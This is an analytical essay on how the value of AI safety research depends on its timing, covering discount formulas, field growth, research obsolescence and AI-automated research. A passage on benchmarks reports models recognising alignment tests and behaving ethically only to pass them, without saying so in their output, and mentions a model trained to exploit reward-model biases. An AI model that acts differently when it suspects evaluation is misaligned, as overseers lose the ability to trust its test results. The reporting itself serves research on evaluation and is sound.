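An uncertain deadline partly rescues it. Suppose the yearly chance of the deadline is always h, and that every extra year before the deadline multiplies total effort by 1 + g. Delaying research by a year removes the nearest deadline from the sum. Each deadline that remains is 1 − h times as likely as the one a year before it, and has 1 + g times as much total effort. The whole sum therefore shrinks to

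(1 − h)/(1 + g)

of what it was. The crowding factor is back, multiplied by the lateness factor. With growth of 21% a year, Ord's rate of 4% gives a discount of 21%, and Greenblatt's rates of 11% and 15% give 26% and 30%. Clark's 30% gives 42%. So a funder with fairly long timelines can end up near the Center's default, mostly because of growth, while short timelines push the rate well above it. But these results need both rates to stay constant for as long as the deadline might be ahead, which neither Ord's forecast nor any plausible forecast of field growth allows.

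### How much research there will be

The September 2025 count recorded about 600 technical researchers and about 500 people in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The 21% growth rate comes from an exponential curve fitted to the number of technical researchers since 2010. An earlier curve, fitted to the 2022 data, predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, fewer than the 620 later counted at active organisations.

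If the field has always grown by 21% a year, all its past work adds up to about 5.2 times its current yearly output, or roughly 3,100 research-years for 600 people by September 2025. If growth continues at the same pace, the total reaches about 5,900 by the end of 2028, 15,300 by the end of 2033 and 103,000 by the end of 2043. Using these totals in the three-deadline example, with the same probabilities, lowers the weight for 2030 from 0.35 to 0.32 and for 2035 from 0.09 to 0.05.

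The count is probably too low. It covers only people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics and company researchers who do safety work elsewhere. It also lists 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, while someone who works there estimated 18. Of 954 safety papers from two of 2026's main machine-learning conferences, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The field could be several times larger than the count. This matters little for the date weight, because multiplying every total by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

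The growth rate matters much more, and publication data suggest that it may be far above 21%. The three largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. ICLR and ICML alone had already accepted 999 in 2026. Papers are a poor measure of research-years, though. An AI model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts, the conferences nearly doubled in size between 2023 and 2025, and some researchers may have started to describe existing work as safety. Still, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 6.1% over those two years, so bigger conferences don't explain all of the growth. If total effort grew by 50% a year and the deadline had an 11% chance of arriving each year, research would lose 41% of its value with each year of delay.

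Slower growth is more plausible over longer periods. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how much good extra work does under different timelines. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money, has grown by 10–25% a year. It finds it plausible that similar growth will continue for another 10 to 20 years, but warns that the movement could fizzle out or lose its resources. At 10% a year, a 2043 deadline comes with about 4 times as much total effort as a 2028 deadline, and at 25% it comes with 28 times as much.

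Forethought also expects effort from outside the community to grow. Governments and philanthropists would have longer to notice the risk of AI taking over, and slower AI progress would give them more time to respond once the danger was obvious. R(T) would therefore rise faster than one would estimate from the number of current safety researchers.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about the same ratio. They estimated how much more work AI safety would receive if AI came in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20. The five answers were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. Even 30 is small for a gap of several decades, since 25 years of growth at 21% would multiply the total by more than 100. At least some of the respondents must have expected growth to level off.

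If the field stops growing, later research keeps more of its value. For example, if the technical field grows by 21% a year until it reaches 2,000 people at the start of 2032 and then stays at that size, total effort by the end of 2043 would be about 34,000 research-years, compared with 103,000 if growth continued. In the three-deadline example, the weight for 2035 would then be 0.14, almost three times as high as with uninterrupted growth, while the weight for 2030 would rise only from 0.32 to 0.39. Assumptions about the 2030s therefore matter much more to someone funding undergraduates than to someone choosing between research in 2027 and 2030.

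### Are the returns really logarithmic?

Everything after the lateness formula depends on the assumption that marginal value falls as 1/R. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this assumption does much of the work in the 2015 models, and that a different rate of decline could substantially change their conclusions. A funder can check how much by keeping the deadlines, probabilities and invented totals of the example, and changing only the way returns diminish:

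| Marginal value falls as | Weight in 2030 | Weight in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (lateness alone) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1/√R | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 1/R (logarithmic returns) | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 1/R^1.5 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The second row works out to a discount of about 20% a year up to 2030, which is the Center's default, and the last row to almost 40%.

Some theoretical reasons favor staying near 1/R. The argument from ignorance applied to one problem with a single threshold, but AI safety consists of many problems. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields in *Areas of endeavour*. Suppose the difficulties of a field's problems are spread over several orders of magnitude, harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit.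 Choosing the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort produces a similar pattern.

The pattern weakens when a field starts to run out of problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers divide their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal value falls by a factor of 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. This is very close to the 1/√R row of the table. By then the researchers have solved 81 of the 100 problems and are concentrating their effort on the rest. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect is common in practice, because research tends to open up new questions as fast as it settles old ones. AI safety also doesn't appear to have solved anything like four-fifths of its problems.

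People who compare causes often assume logarithmic returns without deriving them. A standard way to estimate the value of extra work is to multiply a problem's importance by its tractability and its neglectedness, where neglectedness is 1/R and R is the work already done. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that this formula is true by definition, whatever the returns look like. Returns are logarithmic only if tractability (here, the progress from a 1% increase in effort) stays the same as R grows. The 2026 career calculator relies on nearly the same assumption. By default, each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the remaining risk, so marginal value falls roughly as R^−1.07. The calculator's author took the idea from a suggestion of 5–10% in an online discussion and found no measurement to support it.

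The assumption fails badly if a problem requires a large, predictable investment before anything works. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raising total spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, because neither sum could pay for making and distributing billions of doses. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. The Global Priorities Project's essay covers this case by treating the problem as a fixed amount of routine work plus a part of unknown difficulty.

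AI safety could be like this if making a powerful system safe takes, say, 20,000 research-years of routine engineering and testing, plus an unknown amount of original research. In the three-deadline example, the 10,000 research-years done by the end of 2028 would then be too few. Research in 2030 would be worth exactly as much as research in 2027, since both would be in time for the only deadlines anyone could meet. Research in 2035 would still have a weight of only 0.08, because extra work would help most with the 2033 deadline, which would leave 5,000 research-years after the routine work.

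The effect would be different if researchers knew a method that was sure to work but took about 100,000 research-years. An extra research-year would then matter most if the total would otherwise fall just short. Only the 2043 deadline leaves enough time to get that close, so research in 2035 could be worth nearly as much as research in 2027.

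## Early research that becomes obsolete

If everyone knew the deadline was the end of 2043, the formulas so far would give a research-year in 2027 the same value as one in 2040. But someone working in 2027 has to guess what AI will look like 16 years later, and may spend the year on a kind of system that nobody ends up building. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in his 2014 essay on the timing of labour. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would reduce it.

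Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI wasn't the largest risk, that this part of AI wasn't the important part, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. In each case the researcher would have achieved more by waiting. Ord thought it quite plausible that doing specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later.

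Ord also describes four effects that favour early work, such as training people and building a movement. He makes an exception for some specific research, because somebody has to find out early whether a risk is credible, and early results can earn a field enough academic respect to attract other researchers. A reader of his essay added at the time that concrete research teaches people things that no amount of theorising would.

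### A relevance factor

Let ρ(g) be the share of a research-year's value that survives a gap of g years between the work and the deadline. The value of research at time t is then proportional to

V(t) = sum of p(T) × ρ(T − t) / R(T) over all deadlines T later than t + k.

The Center for AI Safety's relevance weight is something else, since it compares topics and ρ compares dates.

Ord's estimate suggests a rough size for ρ. Experts surveyed shortly before the essay gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so Ord took most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Losing nine-tenths of the value over that time means losing 6–9% a year. At 8%, ρ(g) = 0.92^g, which is 0.66 after 5 years, 0.43 after 10 and about a tenth after 28. So the figure of a tenth depends on the long timelines of 2014. If research is done in 2027 and the deadline is 2038, Ord's current median, the same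 yearly loss leaves 40% of the value.

With a deadline known to be 2043, research in 2040 is now worth three times as much as research in 2027. One might expect nearsightedness to favour waiting when the deadline is uncertain, too. In the three-deadline example it does the opposite if the loss depends on the gap:

| Year of research | Relevance constant | 8% lost per year of gap | Relevance rises with the date |
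|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2035 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Research in 2027 gets most of its value from the 2028 deadline, and little of it becomes obsolete in so short a time. By 2030 that deadline has passed, and the remaining ones are 3 and 13 years away, so someone working in 2030 is further from the remaining deadlines, on average, than someone working in 2027 was from all three. If the yearly chance of the deadline and the growth rate of total effort are both constant, researchers in every year face the same range of gaps between their work and the deadline, so ρ drops out of the date weight. Nearsightedness then makes all research less valuable but gives no reason to wait.

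The last column is based on the assumption that research instead becomes 8.7% more valuable with each calendar year, the same rate as in the middle column (1/0.92 = 1.087). The reason is that researchers in 2035 will probably understand the problem better than researchers in 2027, whether AI arrives in 2036 or 2050. This assumption makes waiting more attractive for every deadline. The two assumptions are easy to confuse because they give identical weights when the deadline is known. Which is closer to the truth depends on why research loses its value.

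A new kind of AI system can make results about the old kind irrelevant. Suppose one arrives with probability λ each year, and a share s of the value survives the change. Then

ρ(g) = s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)^g.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of AI system has a 10% chance of arriving each year and that research keeps 30% of its value after the change. After a ten-year gap, the research would keep 54% of its value on average. However long the gap, that average never falls below the 30% that survives the change, so a new kind of system can't by itself explain Ord's figure of one tenth unless almost none of the value survives.

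Research can also lose its value while AI systems stay much the same, because researchers learn that they asked the wrong question or that a simpler method works better. Better tools can also make a correct result much quicker to reproduce. If a result takes 1,000 hours in 2027 but only 50 with the tools of 2035, having it already saves only 50 hours in 2035. It has then lost 95% of its value, unless somebody used it in the meantime. If several causes of lost value are independent, the fractions they leave multiply, so three causes that each leave half the value would together leave an eighth. Improvements in understanding and tools depend mostly on the date, as in the last column of the table.

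### A bet against gradient descent

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, began looking for new foundations on which to build AI that people could align, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, MIRI's director, didn't know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The work was also moving too slowly for the time he thought was left before AGI.

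MIRI lost most of the direct results of the research it began in 2017, which had been its largest focus for several years. The organisation as a whole spent about $7.4 million in 2020. The large language models that followed were all trained with gradient descent. MIRI had also kept most of the work private, so outsiders could reuse little of it. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old ideas, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI still supported the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

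The part of MIRI's 2020 output that dealt with ordinary machine learning carried over more easily to later research. Evan Hubinger spent much of that year comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them based on the training methods of the time. By 2026 he had co-authored Anthropic research on reading the internal states of language models.

MIRI's case is an imperfect example of nearsightedness, because MIRI gave up for lack of progress two years before ChatGPT came out. It is better evidence about a common response to nearsightedness. People who expect research on today's AI to become obsolete may decide to work on foundations for a different kind of AI. That work loses its value if the current kind lasts.

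### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has lasted much better. People judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs they would rate highly. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) recounts that Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI to work on it in 2017. A prototype that year used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and didn't look good enough to scale up. Transformers then replaced LSTMs as the basis of language models. OpenAI's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up made the method nearly ready for commercial products.

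The method remained useful after this change because it doesn't depend on the details of the network. It needs a model that produces outputs and a person who can judge them. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, have the same requirements.

RLHF also made other safety research unnecessary. Christiano thinks that much of the older alignment work solved parts of the problem that RLHF solves, and that a lot of it would have mattered only if RLHF had needed an impractical number of human judgements.

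The follow-up research did worse. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano concedes that most of it didn't work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seems to have started working only on later models. Researchers could have waited for those models and studied methods suited to smaller ones in the meantime. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Negative results can therefore go out of date too, because the failure of debate on small models doesn't show that it would fail on larger ones.

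Even the success of RLHF is weaker evidence for the value of early research than it looks. Christiano believes somebody would have developed the method eventually, so the early work should get credit only for making it available sooner and for what people learned from it in the extra time. Although Christiano's own early research lasted, he expects the great majority of effective safety work to come from people who study systems much closer to being dangerous, which is essentially Ord's view.

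### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features that people can recognise as concepts. Many interpretability researchers were excited about SAEs in 2023 and 2024 because a readable account of a model's activations might reveal deception or hidden goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on them for much of 2024.

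In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests in ways the detector hadn't seen before. A linear probe, a very simple classifier applied directly to the activations, was almost perfect. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar disguises. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only half the gap, and their team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

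Other researchers had similar experiences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers, describes how promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative to compare with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features in an artificial test built so that those features were known in advance.

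This loss occurred because researchers learned that the method did less than they had hoped, which they could have learned sooner. It wasn't caused by a new kind of AI, since developers were building transformer-based language models in both 2023 and 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's team explains its change of direction and admits that it had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. In six months of work following an influential early paper, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make models understandable. Delaying the same research until 2030 wouldn't have fixed that mistake, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute all of the loss to nearsightedness.

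Much of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remains useful. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. It also argues that interpretability researchers' skills and tools apply to other safety problems. A researcher's newsletter, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the wider loss of interest an overcorrection.

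The idea of compressing activations into something readable also continued in another form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They tested this on a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. AI agents with the new tool could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd preferences, but not the general idea behind all the preferences. Kantamneni was a lead author of both this paper and the 2025 criticism of SAEs.

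An evaluator in 2026 would place a low value on sparse autoencoder (SAE) research from 2024 if they counted only its results, and a much higher value if they also counted the people it trained and the methods that grew out of it.

### How quickly does AI research age?

Three cases are too few to estimate a yearly rate of obsolescence, and they aren't a random sample, since people are more likely to write histories of prominent successes and failures than of ordinary projects. Measurements from related kinds of research give some idea of how quickly research becomes obsolete.

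*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. On an index of general capability, the models in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. By that measure, the median paper's models were about a year out of date when tested. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

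These numbers are an unreliable measure of obsolescence. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points, or about four months by the same yardstick. The sample also consists of applied studies, not safety research. Finally, a result for an old model may still hold for a new one, but confirming that requires repeating the test.

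### Do benchmarks last longer?

The Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that benchmarks and evaluations would outlast changes in the design of AI systems. This looks right as a claim about design. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks. The oldest was more than nine years old, which makes it older than the transformer, and still had an up-to-date leaderboard.

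A benchmark can lose its value without any change in its design. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from one another. By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, and the difference between the age groups wasn't statistically significant. If benchmarks lost half their value every few years, the older group should look far worse. But the comparison probably understates the effect of age, because the study excluded benchmarks without up-to-date results, which would include many old ones that people have abandoned.

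A saturated benchmark may still have helped developers solve the problem it measured. The benchmarks above were mostly general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and safety evaluations can fail in a more worrying way. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

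A model's written output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their new tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs of recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the written output never expressed suspicion. The tool also flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, so the lowest of these rates may be noise. Making the tests more realistic tended to reduce the signs.

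The Center's claim therefore needs qualifying, because evaluations can last if somebody keeps repairing them. The alignment tests remained useful because interpretability research gave researchers a way to deal with the model's awareness of being tested. A funder who pays for a benchmark in 2027 should expect either to pay for its maintenance or to see it lose much of its value as models improve.

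Short timelines do little to keep a benchmark from becoming obsolete, because benchmarks go out of date as AI advances, and AI has to advance about as far to reach dangerous capabilities by 2029 as by 2043. For work like this, a ρ that depends only on the number of years overstates how durable early research is when the deadline is near.

### What a new paradigm would leave

Most current safety research breaks the problem into smaller parts and studies them in language models. Greenblatt and a critic have debated whether this work will help if a fundamentally different way of building AI arrives before superintelligence.

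One critic thinks that research fields have large central problems, and that if the current paradigm can't solve the central problem of alignment, progress on smaller parts of that problem probably won't carry over to the paradigm that can. The critic also considers it extremely obvious that a new paradigm will arrive before superintelligence, and can't think of any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on a vastly superhuman system.

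Greenblatt answers that many fields advance mainly through small improvements that can be combined. In deep learning, for example, a better source of training data works with almost any network design, and even large design changes often keep many old components. Paradigm shifts in such fields have made much earlier work useless, but they are often rare. Greenblatt agrees that one will probably come before wildly superhuman AI, but it may not come before AI systems can replace human researchers, and human safety research may only have to stay useful until then. People could then hand the remaining technical and strategic work to AI systems they had good reason to trust, which could deal with whatever came next. Greenblatt thinks careful use of current methods might bring the risk from a handover to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%.

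The critic's main objection is that the handover itself requires an answer to the hard problem. AI systems might produce alignment research that looks convincing but stops working when the paradigm changes. To notice this, people would need to understand what carries over from one paradigm to the next. Greenblatt replies that people could find other ways to tell whether the AI systems' judgement is good enough, without checking each piece of research. The critic thinks the core of the problem is finding reliable checks of that sort and making sure that the systems' more powerful successors stay aligned.

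Much of this dispute is about how long the research has to stay useful. The invented values used earlier were a 10% yearly chance of a new paradigm and 30% of the research's value surviving it. With those values, research that only has to last three years until a handover keeps 81% of its value on average. If the research must help with superintelligence itself, and a new paradigm is certain to come first, it keeps 30%. Both sides could therefore agree on how often paradigms change and still disagree about the value of the research by a factor of almost three.

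DeepMind's interpretability team takes a position close to Greenblatt's. If timelines are short, it expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. If the paradigm changes, the habit of studying the most advanced systems should help researchers adapt. The team admits that much interpretability work doesn't transfer well, and suggests prioritizing questions that have stayed relevant across several network designs, such as how networks store more concepts than they have neurons.

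A reader of the team's essay raised the opposite worry, that researchers who choose projects for their expected usefulness within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton couldn't have predicted how people would use mechanics before he worked it out. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but thinks too many already prefer it.

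## Whether AI labour replaces or multiplies human research

A result from 2027 could stay perfectly relevant until the deadline and still be worth little, because AI systems might have produced it in an afternoon shortly before anyone needed it. The essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses a common version of this worry, which is that most of the safety research that matters will happen in crunch time. Step by step, the argument goes:

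1. AI systems will do most safety research in crunch time.
2. They will do far more of it than people could, because they work many times faster and can run in many copies.
3. A year of AI research can stand in for a year of human research.
4. A human research-year today therefore adds very little.

People who argue this way usually don't state the third step. The essay calls this step an additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative model, in which the usefulness of AI research is limited by how well people can direct and judge it.

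### Two formulas

Suppose people do H research-years before the deadline and AI systems do the equivalent of A. In the additive model total effort is H + A. With logarithmic returns, one more human research-year is worth

1/(H + A).

In the multiplicative model effort is H × A. The logarithm of a product is a sum, ln H + ln A, so one more human research-year is worth

1/H,

and A drops out. AI labour takes nothing away from the value of human research.

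Suppose H is 25,000, the invented total for the 2033 deadline in the earlier example, and A is 250,000. Half a million AI researchers working at human speed would do 250,000 research-years of work in six months. A human research-year is then worth 1/275,000 in the additive model and 1/25,000, or 11 times as much, in the multiplicative one. A funder who gives the multiplicative model only a 10% chance should value human research twice as highly as the additive model implies, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/11 is about 0.18, which is twice 1/11.

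If returns are logarithmic, a human research-year in the multiplicative model adds as much to the chance of success as it would with no AI labour, namely 1/H. The essay suggests that in this model whatever people learn today is worth ten times as much in crunch time, which may be true of the amount of research they can direct but not of the chance of success.

Taken literally, H × A also can't describe the present, because with no AI labour it would make decades of human research worth nothing. A better version is H × (1 + a), where a is the amount of AI work that each human research-year makes usable. One more human research-year still raises the total by a fraction 1/H. H has to include what people learned before crunch time, which will be most of it. If H is 25,000 research-years, a field of 1,000 people would contribute only 500 of them, or 2%, in a six-month crunch time.

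The two models also give different date weights. The table uses the same three deadlines as before and adds 250,000 research-years of AI labour ahead of each.

| | Value of a research-year in 2027 | Weight in 2030 | Weight in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Additive | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Multiplicative | 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

In the additive model, human research in 2027 loses more than nine-tenths of its value. But research in 2030 and 2035 loses value too, and the weights are close to what lateness alone would give (0.70 and 0.40). AI labour on this scale nearly removes the extra advantage that diminishing returns gave to early research, but the weights still don't rise above 1. So even if all four steps of the argument are right, human research is worth little at any date. That may be a reason to do something else, but it isn't a reason to do the same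 research later. Waiting would make sense only if a person could achieve more per year later, for instance because of better tools.

### When judgement is the bottleneck

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If no project can be finished until every task is done, the multiplicative model holds for as long as people have to do any of the tasks. If AI does 80% of the work on each project almost instantly, people can finish five times as many projects. If it does 99%, they can finish a hundred times as many. Output is proportional to H in both cases, so a human research-year is worth 1/H. That value falls abruptly to 1/(H + A) only when AI can do the last 1%. Real bottlenecks are softer, since AI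 can do the last task badly or people can skip it, but it would still be a mistake to expect human research to lose value in proportion to the share of work that AI does.

Choosing what to work on and judging the results may well be the last research tasks that AI takes over. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the research priorities, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

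By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If agent and human labour simply add together, the agents do about as much work as 40% of the team, and one human workday is worth roughly 14 agent-workdays (5.7/0.4). This is a crude estimate from a hypothetical question, but it shows that running time could badly overstate A.

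A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, described in Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?*, gives another reason to doubt that AI labour simply adds up. In the model, an agent is like a robot that picks every apple below a certain height. In March 2026 an agent could find improvements to the best existing algorithms worth about a week of skilled work, but running it twice didn't give two weeks' worth, because the remaining improvements were too hard for it. If safety research is like this, the second step of the argument fails for the hard problems however many copies of the system are running, and people should spend their time now on those problems.

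Which branches are those? Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds:

- carrying out a well-specified experiment or proof, which Africa expected in March to be almost fully automated within 6–12 months;
- open-ended technical work in an established area, such as designing a new evaluation;
- formalisation, which turns a vague concern into a precise question, for example by defining deceptive alignment clearly enough to test for it;
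- strategic judgement about what the field should work on.

Africa thinks formalisation is the main bottleneck and expects strategic judgement to be automated last. AI might make people about twice as productive at formalisation by suggesting and criticising ideas, but Africa expects no larger change before autumn 2027. Africa acknowledges that the evidence for these estimates is thin because there are no good benchmarks for formalisation. McHale and Oettl (2026) also treat human judgement as indispensable for some research tasks, but they assume this in their model and did not measure it.

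Forecasts like these can go wrong quickly. Africa also guessed that mathematics work would become automated 6–12 months later than machine-learning experiments. Seven months after that guess, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Africa lists several developments that could end the formalisation bottleneck just as suddenly, such as easy ways to check claims about alignment, or the discovery that research taste is only reasoning plus a large search. At OpenAI, the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that interviewees discussed came from people, but agents helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

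A reader of the essay on the two models makes a similar reply. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem can study the problem in order to supervise them as a professor supervises graduate students. Or they can work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people use stronger AI systems without increasing the chance of catastrophe. The reader prefers scalable oversight because it helps with everybody's problems and a lack of it could keep people from using the best systems at all, whereas supervision won't be the bottleneck for long. The essay's author answers that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to hold it constant, and that measuring it would take the research the reader wants to skip. The reader thinks two plans could be treated as equally risky if a company's safety team were equally worried by both.

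Such judgements are crude, but the disagreement over how long human judgement stays the bottleneck matters less than it seems. People have to supervise the research until they hand it over to AI systems, and deciding when to do that is itself a judgement about AI research. Even if human judgement is the bottleneck for only the first few months of crunch time, people may make that decision during those months.

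### What can wait

Different kinds of research therefore call for different models. One researcher in interpretability and anomaly detection worried that it was the wrong time to do that work, because AI could probably automate much of it and people might not need it to use the first advanced systems safely. This suggests sorting present research by whether people need it before they can safely use early advanced AI and whether AI will be slow to automate it.

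Research that people need early, such as testing control methods, should happen now. Control methods aim to keep an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Research that AI will be slow to automate should also happen now if it will help to align later systems. Ideally, this research would also make other work easy to automate. For instance, it may be hard to use AI to define a good explanation of a neural network, but once people have a definition, AI systems can search for explanations that meet it. Other research can wait until AI makes it easy to do.

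The essay's reader has a similar list, and adds hard-to-automate problems that a few years of human effort could make easy to automate. In the additive model, this effort is valuable because it makes A larger, though it might look like a poor use of time because it solves nothing by itself.

The researcher who proposed the sorting had two reservations. The first was that concepts are hard to develop without empirical work, so conceptual research may need some experiments now that AI could do more cheaply later. These experiments would probably look different from ones done for their own sake. The second was that the researcher didn't much trust forecasts of what AI will automate first, and concluded that the field's mix of projects perhaps shouldn't differ extremely from one that ignored automation. The surprise in mathematics supports this caution. Someone else pointed out that doing a task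 by hand may give people the experience they need to automate it.

For engineering-heavy projects, *You should delay engineering heavy research* offers a rule of thumb, which is to assume that coding time halves every year. Work that needs a year of coding now would need three months in two years' time. If coding is a share c of a project that takes one research-year today, the project will take

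1 − c + c/4

research-years in two years. A project that is 60% coding falls to 0.55. At the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount rate, a research-year in two years counts for 0.64, but it would finish 1/0.55 = 1.8 such projects, so waiting gives 0.64 × 1.8 = 1.16 times as much value. The break-even point is about 48% coding. A project that is 30% coding should start now, provided the 20% rate doesn't already include better tools.

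A researcher waiting for AI to improve can start with projects that need little coding. The essay's author reviewed their own papers from 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. One studied attacks on models that were out of date within a year, and would have been more relevant and taken much less work in 2026. But writing the papers had made the author a stronger researcher. Someone who leaves all the practical work until AI can do it may not know enough by then to direct the AI, which is a serious disadvantage in the multiplicative model.

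### Unfinished research as a starting point

Some research, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions), could not become useful for decades if only people worked on it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that such research is still worth doing even if timelines are short. Nesov accepts that AI systems may soon do most of the research, but thinks that people will still have to choose what to give them. People can ask an AI system to continue a half-finished line of research. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. The better people understand the line of research, the better they can direct the AI and tell whether the direction was a good one.

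Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, objects that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by perhaps a factor of ten. Time spent on theory could instead go to policy or the safety of existing systems. If the theory is misguided, giving it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas, so it might be better to give them less guidance of higher quality. People who have invested in long-range theory also have a motive to believe an argument that it still matters.

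Nesov's argument still holds against most of these objections, because research that keeps a tenth of its original usefulness still has some value. Whether a tenth is enough depends on the alternatives. Someone who could do agent foundations or control research equally well should probably switch to control if timelines are short, while someone whose best alternative is twenty times worse shouldn't. The risk of entrenching bad ideas is more worrying, because it could make some early research harmful. It is also a reason to record failed attempts and open doubts along with the results.

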